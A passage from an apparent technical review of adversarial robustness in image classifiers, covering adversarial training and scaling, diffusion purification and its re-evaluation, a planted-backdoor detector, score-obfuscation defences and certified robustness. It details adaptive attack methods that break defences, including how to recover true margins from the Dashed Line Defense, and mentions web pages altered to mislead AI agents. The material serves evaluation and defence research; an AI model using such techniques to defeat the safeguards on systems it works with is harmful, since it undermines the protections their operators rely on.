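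That failure is called *catastrophic overfitting*. The network learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports tests of several one-step methods on a WideResNet. The plain method gave 61.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, but 0% at 10/255. Clean accuracy stays high during the collapse, so measuring it does not reveal the problem. A modified one-step method avoided the collapse and reached 42.43% at 8/255. Huang and colleagues report 55.27% for ten-step training on a slightly deeper WideResNet, so training with the faster one-step attack still seems to produce a much less robust network.

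A more successful way to reduce computation is to use the stronger attack only at the end of training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained first on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the second stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5% under a 20-step attack. Using three-step attacks in the first stage as well doubled that stage's computation without improving the result.

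### Why generated images help

Adversarial training also needs more data than ordinary training. On a small dataset, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall partway through training because the network is fitting the particular attacked images it has seen. This happens even though the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady.

Most of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 has come from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. The defender trains one on the CIFAR-10 images, generates millions of new labelled images, and uses them in adversarial training. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. With only real images, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under a 40-step attack. With nine generated images for every real one, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. With only generated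 images, robust accuracy was almost as high, at 73.56%.

Training on generated images works surprisingly well, given that the generator has seen no real photographs beyond those in the original training set. Researchers have usually credited the quality of the images, but Huang and colleagues suspect that quality may not be the main reason. They found that networks trained on generated images represent the information used for classification in fewer internal dimensions.

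They also trained the classifier to make its internal representation of an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's representation of the same picture. Without generated images, this raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% and its clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. For a vision transformer already trained with 50 million generated images, robust accuracy rose only from 71.31% to 72.03%.

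### How far would more computing power go?

In 2024, the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71%, while clean accuracy was close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the gap came from a lack of scale. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FID scores from 35.54 to 1.65. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, and a score of 0 is a perfect match.

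They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on attacked test images. The main one has this form:

loss = A / Nʳ + B / Dˢ + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images. In their version, B and E also depend on image quality, so better generators lower E.

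The formulas implied that a defender with good generated images should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, and that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point. The largest run, a WideResNet trained on 500 million samples, set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

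Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. They estimated that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is hundreds of millions of times more than their record run used, and would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, from one family of networks and one training method. It is better evidence that enlarging those networks was a poor route to human-level robustness than of how much computation any future method would need.

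### When the attacked image no longer fits its label

A ceiling at 90% needs an explanation, because the attacks are supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged. To look for one, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people classified the attacked versions, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and later classified the originals. GPT-4, which can read images, also classified the attacked versions.

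The people also got many of the attacked images wrong. If they had labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling calculated from the formulas. On the same assumption, GPT-4's would have been 85.31%.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network because the attack had made the image look like another class. The rest had become too unclear to identify.

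The study tested only three people, all from the research team, which is too few to measure the upper limit of human accuracy on attacked images precisely. They also misclassified some of the unaltered originals, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. But it is hard to dismiss the basic finding that an attack within the standard perturbation budget can change what a picture shows. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and an attack on a robust network has to alter the features the network relies on, which people may rely on too.

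### The best results since then

The CIFAR-10 record has risen slowly since Bartoldson's study. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added a processing step to adversarially trained networks. The step suppresses small variations in each internal feature around its average, which weakens the attacker's perturbation more than it harms ordinary classification. Added to the record-holding WideResNet, it raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. It could also flatten the gradients an attack needs, so the 1.57-point gain needs testing with adaptive attacks beyond AutoAttack.

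Wu and colleagues came close to this figure without the extra step. They trained a large vision transformer for longer and reached 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy.

On ImageNet, researchers use a smaller budget of 4/255, so the scores are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10. The biggest advance there came from Wang, Li and colleagues, who trained a network with one billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model in their comparison.

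| Test and budget | Work | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
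| ImageNet, 4/255 | Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 76.30% | 56.42% |

The 2026 models are considerably smaller than the record holders, so their lower scores do not mean that methods have got worse. Public competition has slowed, however. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench in July 2026, the two results by Amini and colleagues led the rankings, and the newest model listed dated from 2024. Even the CIFAR-10 leader is 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended classifier.

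### Changes the classifier did not train on

Adversarial training lowers the loss inside the region that the training attack explores. The training objective does not reward stability outside that region, and regions with similar descriptions can have very different shapes.

For CIFAR-10 images with values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 each allow some changes that the other rules out. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in an image by about 0.03 each. A change that uses this whole budget has a straight-line (ℓ2) length of 0.03137 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

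Patches and rotations fall outside both norm bounds. A sticker covering 5 by 5 pixels can change 75 colour values by any amount. A slight rotation can move the edge of a dark roof over a pixel that showed bright sky, changing that pixel's value by almost its full range. People barely notice the rotation, but it can be a very large perturbation under either norm.

Even strong models lose robustness when an attack uses a different norm from the one used in training. The 2026 vision transformer that Huang and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 73.68% against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. The leading model on RobustBench's ℓ2 track scored 87.28% at the same budget, according to Bunzel.

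*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports a broader comparison of image classifiers, each trained against one attack and tested against twelve. The twelve included recolouring, spatial warping (bending the picture slightly), and laying a kaleidoscope pattern over the image. The final column gives the share of images that a classifier got right under every one of the twelve attacks.

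| Trained against | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | Kaleidoscope | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.5% | 58.4% | 81.7% | 43.5% | 67.8% | 30.8% | 13.2% |
| ℓ2 | 90.0% | 7.6% | 84.0% | 5.3% | 33.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Warping | 83.3% | 1.5% | 77.6% | 69.8% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 1.0% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks carried over best to other attacks, although the results depend on how strong the testers made each attack. The classifier trained this way scored 61.7% on average across the twelve attacks, but an attacker who could try all twelve on each image would succeed on 87% of images. The researchers also added a training penalty intended to make robustness carry over better. At its best setting, it raised the score against such an attacker from 13.2% to 16.0%.

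Protection also weakens as the attacker's budget grows. Huang and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 3.4 points of accuracy when the budget rose from zero to 2/255, but a further 19.7 between 2/255 and 8/255. That is roughly twice the loss per unit of budget, and nothing in the training would stop the decline at 8/255. Defenders can train for a larger budget, but the task becomes harder. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the best one-step method reached 76.14% accuracy at 2/255, 62.12% at 4/255 and 25.89% at 10/255.

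### Is the problem scale, or the benchmark?

The strongest evidence that scaling up helps comes from ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues increased the network size, the dataset and the length of training together, using about 15 times as much computing power as the previous best result, and saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. Enlarging the network alone helped less. Their second-largest network did no better than one of half its size when both were trained on the original ImageNet images, but it did better when both had about ten times as many images.

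Scale also improved protection against attacks not used in training. Their largest model was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, yet it scored 70.4% against ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. The best earlier ℓ∞-trained model in their comparison scored 56.2% and 33.8%. However, all three types of attack make small numerical changes to pixels, and none involves a patch or a rotation.

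Results on CIFAR-10 are less encouraging. The slow improvement since 2024 fits the forecast by Bartoldson and colleagues, although better designs reduce the computation needed. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a vision transformer slightly outperformed the older WideResNet while needing 44% fewer operations to process an image. This saving is useful but tiny compared with the increase in computing power that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human-level performance would require.

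They conclude instead from the ceiling that the benchmark needs to be fixed. If a perturbation changes an image of a horse so much that people would call it a deer, a classifier that answers "deer" is arguably right, but the test counts this as an error. They propose removing such images from the test and designing attacks that don't change what the picture shows.

This criticism is sound, because invalid test images make perfect robustness impossible on this benchmark, but it explains only part of the model's shortfall. Removing the 727 invalid images raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between the model and people stayed at about 17 points, so the invalid images do not account for it.

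Robust accuracy is also limited as a target because a classifier can be stable around ordinary photographs and still divide classes differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. These figures are less bad than they seem, because exactly one of the two classifiers could match a person's choice on each picture, so the average had to be 50%.

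A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately unusual, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs. But adversarial training had not taught these models to classify unfamiliar images as people do, and a higher RobustBench score would not by itself show that a later model had learned to.

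## Can hostile inputs be cleaned or detected before classification?

Adversarial training changes the classifier and protects it mainly against the kinds of change it trained on. A defender can instead clean each input to remove changes an attacker may have made, or reject inputs that look hostile. One cleaning step can protect many classifiers without retraining them or assuming a particular norm. But most of these defences lose much of their protection when the attacker accounts for the cleaning or detection step.

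### Compression, smoothing and noise

Attacks that adjust each pixel separately tend to produce fine, grainy changes, while the shape of a cat extends across much of the picture. Simple transformations can exploit this difference in scale. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a smoothing filter averages each pixel with its neighbours. Random resizing or added noise disrupts the match between a perturbation and the exact pixels the attacker computed it for.

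These steps take very little time, but they also blur useful detail. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, tested a smoothing filter on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to short text descriptions. Against attacks with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the filter raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures from 0% to 30.5%, but it lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 63.9% to 58.1%.

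Reported results can look much better than this when the attack is weak. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists a best result of 89% on CIFAR-10 for data compression, but the only attack it lists against that defence is the one-step gradient sign method.

Transforming an input to remove a perturbation assumes that the attacker computed the perturbation without accounting for the transformation. An adaptive attacker includes the transformation in the computation, averaging gradients over many draws if it is random. Compression has no useful gradient, but the attacker can compute gradients as if it were not there. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works because JPEG compression and common smoothing filters leave an ordinary image almost unchanged.

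*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two ways of cleaning inputs, JPEG compression and added noise, on 60 web-shop pages that attackers had altered to mislead AI agents. When the attacker did not know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Under an adaptive attack, which is designed to get past the defence, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1% respectively. The sample is small, but both drops are well outside the reported margins of error.

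### Purification with a diffusion model

Purification makes a much larger change to the image. A generative model rebuilds the picture, and the classifier sees only the rebuilt version. The best-known method is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built on diffusion models. It first mixes the input x with random noise:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise.

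A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the input survives. If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a typical size of 0.32, while a perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.06 on this scale. The noise hides the perturbation but leaves the outline of a cat visible, and the diffusion model fills in new detail to fit that outline.

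The method assumes that the perturbation is faint enough for the noise to mask it and that the rebuilt picture will look like a natural image of the right class. Nie and colleagues proved that attacked and unattacked images become statistically more alike as noise increases. But too much noise also removes the detail the diffusion model needs to recover what the picture showed, so the defender has to find a level in between.

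In its first results, DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it reached between 40.93% and 44.39%, depending on the classifier. It also seemed to protect against unfamiliar attacks. With one set of CIFAR-10 classifiers, DiffPure scored 55.0% against slight spatial distortions, while a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 4.8%.

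The main drawback is speed, because purifying a single input can take dozens of passes through a large network. Nie and colleagues considered the method too slow for real-time use.

In one of their own experiments, removing the randomness from the denoising steps reduced robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. Most of the defence's advantage over others therefore depended on randomness, which makes robustness hard to test properly.

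### Why the first figures fell

An attack on the whole system needs gradients through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results takes more memory than most chips have. Nie and colleagues estimated the gradients with a method that needs little memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether this estimate was good enough for a strong attack.

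Later researchers used checkpointing, which stores only the image at each step and recomputes everything else when needed. This takes longer but gives exact gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that DiffPure did worse when tested this way than its designers had reported. *ADBM* (2024) measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 42.16% with the least noise tested and 49.02% with the most, while clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%.

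Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) give the most thorough re-evaluation in *DiffBreak*, presented at a leading conference in 2025 and revised in February 2026. They found mistakes in earlier checkpointing programs, including rounding errors that made the denoiser run at slightly different time settings when the program computed gradients. Earlier attacks had also averaged over too few random draws. With these problems fixed, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.05% with each attacked image purified once, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study.

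A single purification is also a poor test of a random defence because an attacker can often submit the same image again, as Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had argued in *DiffHammer*. If an attacked image fools the system on 10% of purifications, one trial will usually make it look harmless. But the chance that the system classifies the image correctly on all of ten submissions is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

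Kassis and colleagues therefore counted an image as robust only if the system correctly classified every one of several purified copies. They also tested a stronger version of the defence, which purifies an image several times and takes a majority vote. In the example above, the vote would almost never be wrong, but each decision would take several times as much computation.

| Defence and test | First claim | All copies correct | Majority vote | Majority vote, low-frequency attack |
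|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 70.64% | 17.19% | 39.45% | 3.13% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet | 44.39% | 12.11% | 29.69% | 0% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, vision transformer | 43.18% | 21.09% | 32.81% | 0% |
| MimicDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 92.67% | 2.73% | 25.78% | Not tested |

The middle columns use the standard ℓ∞ budgets. In those columns, DiffPure's tests used ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, and MimicDiffusion's used 128. The re-test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 also used a larger classifier than the test behind the original claim in the table.

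MimicDiffusion's accuracy drops the most. It builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Gradients through this guidance require second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. This omission accidentally masked the gradients, so the attack in the original test had almost none to follow.

The low-frequency attack in the last column changes groups of neighbouring pixels together, which makes the perturbation smoother and harder for noise to mask. It limits the change by visual similarity instead of a norm, so it does not show that DiffPure fails within the standard budget, but it weakens the hope that purification would handle unfamiliar attacks. Adversarial training did no better, as the same attack cut an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.78%.

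Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. The denoiser is itself a neural network with weaknesses, and they prove that an attack with exact gradients steers the whole denoising process towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The proof doesn't establish how often this succeeds, so the main evidence against purification is their measurements. These cover only 256 images per dataset, but the drops are far too large to be sampling error. A smaller, separate experiment in *Keep It Real* (2025) also brought a diffusion purifier down to 14.1% in the worst case. That experiment took two high-end AI chips two days, which helps explain why weak tests were common.

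Majority voting still provides some protection within the standard budgets, but it scores only 39.45% on CIFAR-10, far below the roughly 75% that the best adversarially trained networks reach.

### Newer purifiers

In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) purify an image by repeatedly adjusting it towards a target that combines several denoised versions. Versions made with heavy noise supply the overall structure, and versions made with light noise restore detail. Their tests included the DiffBreak attack, and they report higher robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks than earlier purifiers, although ℓ2 attacks were harder to resist. They also found that a test can greatly overstate robustness if it ignores gradients through the repeated adjustments.

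*PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness from purification and reports 69.08% robust accuracy, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier result. The attacker in this test knew everything about the purifier but used approximate gradients. When Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure with majority voting, accuracy was 72.27% under approximate gradients but 39.45% under exact ones. The PurSAMERE figure therefore needs testing with exact gradients before anyone relies on it. Du and Hill's *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) makes such tests easier by computing exact gradients through long purification processes with limited memory.

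The measured robustness of a diffusion purifier also depends on the attack used to test it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated this robustness, and reports that projected gradient descent, averaged over random draws, gives a more reliable test.

### Detecting hostile inputs with a planted probe

A detector computes a number from the input, or from the activity it causes inside the network, and compares it with a threshold. This works only if hostile inputs score differently from ordinary ones and attackers cannot find hostile inputs that score normally. The second condition is harder to meet, as Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 by bypassing ten detectors.

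*Backdoor as Probe* is a recent attempt to meet both conditions. It borrows the idea of a backdoor, but here the defender plants the hidden rule and the attacker's perturbation sets it off. The method protects CLIP in five steps:

1. Run 1,000 ImageNet pictures and their attacked copies through CLIP. At one layer, record how the attack shifts the network's internal activity on average.
2. Keep only the part of that shift that lies in directions where ordinary pictures cause little activity. This gives a trigger direction, t.
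3. Choose an output direction, y, in which ordinary pictures also cause little activity.
4. Edit the layer's table of weights, W, so that activity along t produces a response along y. The new table is W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖².
5. For each new input, measure the response p along y. If p is below 1.93, classify the input as usual. Otherwise, try to repair it first.

The edit amplifies activity along t. The trigger direction has length 5 and the output direction has length 40, so each unit of this activity adds 40/5 = 8 units of response. Activity of 0.25 would add 2 units, just above the threshold, while ordinary pictures produce almost none.

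To repair a flagged image, the system changes it slightly in three gradient steps. The first two move the network's representation of the image away from where the attacker left it, and the third moves it towards the region that ordinary images occupy. The first two steps matter most, since average robust accuracy across 16 datasets fell from 52.3% to 22.3% without them.

The defence repairs only flagged images, so its processing time depends on the input. An ordinary image took 3.75 milliseconds, compared with 3.37 for unprotected CLIP, and an attacked image took about 57. Average clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.1%. A false alarm here causes an unnecessary repair, but in a system that sends flagged images to people, it would add to their workload.

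### Attacking the probe as well as the classifier

The 52.3% comes from an attack that tries to fool the classifier but makes no effort to avoid the probe. Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which searches for the image that maximises

cross-entropy − β · max(0, p − 1.93).

The first term rewards fooling the classifier. The second subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, whenever the probe's response exceeds its threshold. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 1/255.

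| Penalty weight β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| With the defence | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |

Attacking the detector as well as the classifier cut robust accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%, which is still much higher than the unprotected model's 0.3% under the same attack.

The rise in accuracy to 34.7% at the heaviest penalty reflects a weaker attack rather than a stronger defence. The attacker has only ten steps and a tiny perturbation budget in which to both fool the classifier and evade the probe. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.5 and the probe's response at a rate of 0.8. With β at 0.1, the combined rate is 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42, so the attack brightens the pixel and moves closer to fooling the classifier. With β at 1, the combined rate is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the attack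 darkens the pixel, which lowers the probe's response but makes the correct answer more likely. The unprotected model's accuracy also rose, from 0.3% to 2.6%, even though it has no detector to evade, which confirms this explanation.

A real attacker would choose the weight that works best, so 27.2% is the relevant figure, and it is probably too high. Wang and colleagues tried only three weights above zero, with ten gradient steps each. They also left the repair step out of their attack, searching for images that fool the classifier without setting off the probe. An image that sets off the probe but is still misclassified after repair would serve the attacker just as well. Wesego and Rooshenas's warning applies here, because the repair is itself a short optimisation that a full attack would have to include.

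The perturbation budget is also small. At 4/255, the usual setting for ImageNet, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.3% on collections of everyday objects and 8.2% on scenes. This attack did not target the probe.

### Misleading an attacker who can only send queries

Other defences target black-box attackers who can see a classifier's scores. Such an attacker usually tracks the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the next-highest score. The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the margin shrinks, and repeats this until the margin falls below zero and the label changes. A defender can disrupt this search by reporting false scores while leaving the label unchanged. This adds negligible computation, but honest users also lose accurate confidence scores.

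Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 defence, misleads attackers by reversing the apparent direction of their progress. Its simplest version divides the margin into intervals of length 6 and flips the values within each one, so a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin within an interval therefore sees it grow and discards the change.

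*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) shows how to get around AAA, which was designed for an attacker who always trusts one direction. The attacker starts by accepting changes that shrink the reported margin, switches to changes that increase it when progress stalls, and keeps alternating. On one ImageNet classifier, this cut accuracy under the simple version of AAA from 79.9% to 17.5%. A later version mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent a simple reversal, but accuracy still fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

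The Dashed Line Defense divides each interval of the true margin into narrow bands and alternates between two formulas, so the reported margin does not consistently rise or fall as the true margin increases. For a true margin r between 0 and 6, the reported margin is 1.8 + 0.7r in one set of bands and 1.8 − 0.3r in the other.

| True margin | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the simple version of AAA | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
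| Reported by Dashed Line Defense | 0.30 | 5.23 | 0.36 |

An attacker at 5.0 who wants a smaller reported margin will reject both improvements, while one who wants a larger margin will move to 4.9 but then reject 4.8. Fu and colleagues tried four search strategies, and none reduced the same classifier's accuracy below 66.3%.

However, the strategy behind that figure is a weak attack. It accepts some bad changes to escape traps, and it left even the undefended classifier with 61.5% accuracy, compared with 3.1% under the standard search. A better attack also seems possible. In the first interval, one formula gives values of 1.8 or more and the other gives values of 1.8 or less, so an attacker who knows the settings can tell which formula applied and solve for the true margin. For example, a reported value of 5.23 means a true margin of (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9. None of the four strategies used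 this method, so the results show resistance only to attackers who don't know the settings and don't work them out.

As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, changing scores also has no effect on an attacker who uses only labels. Nor does it affect an attacker who prepares adversarial examples on another model. Some defenders instead look for suspicious patterns in a user's past queries. This limits how many queries an attacker can make, but it doesn't remove the adversarial examples either.

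### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector robust up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. This limits how much easier detection can be than robust classification. Detection may seem easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong, while a robust classifier has to recover the right answer.

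Suppose a system labels a clean photograph of a cat correctly, and for every altered version within 8/255 it either answers "cat" or rejects the image. An attacker then changes the photograph by up to 4/255. If the system accepts the altered image, it must answer "cat". If it rejects the image, we can search all the images within 4/255 of the altered one for any that the system accepts, and use that label. The search always succeeds because the original photograph is in range. Any image it finds is within 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 of the original, so the system must label it "cat" too.

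The search is far too slow to use, because it would have to cover a vast number of possible images. The theorem is more useful as a check on published claims. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a slow classifier can reach 90% at 4/255, but the best known classifiers trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Their designers had not claimed such a breakthrough, and later attacks completely broke many of the 14.

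This check does not disprove a claim, because a slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr replies that no one has found a way to use extra computation at classification time to gain robustness, and that the main limit seems to be a shortage of training data. The construction needs no extra data, so a detector that implies an implausibly robust classifier is still doubtful. An accuracy of 90% at 4/255 would be less surprising now than in 2021, though, because the vision transformer that Huang and colleagues trained in 2026 classifies about 92% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at 2/255 and 72% at 8/255.

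Under the theorem, detection has a limited advantage over classification. Ignoring computation, detecting attacks at 8/255 is about as hard as classifying correctly at 4/255, which is easier than classifying correctly at 8/255. The theorem also concerns attackers who can find the worst possible input, so a detector can still be useful against people who reuse old attacks or who risk being blocked after a few failures, provided that someone can deal with the inputs it rejects. A guarantee against the worst case requires a proof about the classifier's behaviour. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, can provide one.

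## Can a classifier's resistance be proved?

The proof behind a certified defence covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet, so it does not depend on how thoroughly researchers tested the defence. But the limits that researchers can prove are small, and each proof applies only to the kind of input change it describes.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate gives a radius around one input and guarantees that every image within that distance gets the same label. This is useful even if the input has already been attacked. For example, a system might label a picture "cat" and certify the label to a radius of 0.5. If an attacker made the picture by changing an original by 0.5 or less, the system would have labelled the original "cat" too, so the attack did not change the label. When the system cannot certify a large enough radius, it abstains.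 *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes this as the standard way to use a certificate.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified region. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

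Most methods fail to certify some inputs that are in fact robust, so a missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists. A classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under an actual attack, such as AutoAttack.

### Carrying intervals through the layers

The most direct proof would check every permitted input. For common networks this problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long as the network grows. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods could then handle networks with at most about 100,000 internal values.

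Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It starts with an interval for each input value, such as 0.79 to 0.81, and works out the interval that each value in the next layer could fall in. It repeats this layer by layer until it has an interval for every class score. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the label.

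The intervals always contain every value an attacker can produce, but they become too wide as the network gets deeper. For example, a small network might have two inputs, u = 0.8 and v = 0.3, each of which an attacker can move by 0.01. The first layer computes the sum, u + v, and the difference, u − v. The second layer adds these two results and halves the total, which gives u again, then subtracts them and halves the answer, which gives v. The outputs equal the inputs, so they can also move by only 0.01. But the sum and the difference can each move by 0.02, and the second layer's intervals are calculated as if both could reach their worst values at once, so they allow each output to move by 0.02.

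Each further pair of layers doubles the error. After ten layers, the calculated intervals are 0.48 to 1.12 for the first score and −0.02 to 0.62 for the second. They overlap, so the method cannot certify the prediction, although the true scores are still 0.8 and 0.3 and can each move by only 0.01. The intervals are too wide because the method treats the sum and the difference as independent, when both depend on the same two inputs.

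Tighter methods keep some of these relationships but need more computation. Defenders can also train a network so that its intervals stay narrow, but this restricts what the network can learn. Cohen and colleagues reported that no method of this kind had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet.

### Limiting how far a layer can stretch a change

Another approach replaces the separate intervals with a single number, the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. In the example above, the first layer multiplies the Euclidean length of every change by √2 and the second divides it by √2, so a change has its original length after ten layers.

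Write L for the Lipschitz constant. The certified Euclidean radius is then

R = (highest score − next-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because the most damaging change lowers the highest score and raises the second-highest score by the same amount. With scores of 0.8 and 0.3 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Computing the certificate takes only one ordinary pass through the network, because that pass produces both scores.

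Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for an ordinary network, but it is usually far too large. Designers instead build each layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs, then train the network to produce large gaps between scores. Brau and colleagues show why a large gap alone proves little. Near one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's gap fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a limited Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

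This restriction excludes some of the most successful designs. The attention layers in a standard transformer have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) have trained versions of *LipNeXt*, a network without attention, with up to two billion parameters. It mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting parts of its internal representation sideways, which leaves distances unchanged.

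### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's design. It turns any base classifier into a new one that decides by vote among noisy copies of the input:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy.
2. Classify the copies and take the class with the most votes.
3. From the votes, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier gives a fresh noisy copy this class.
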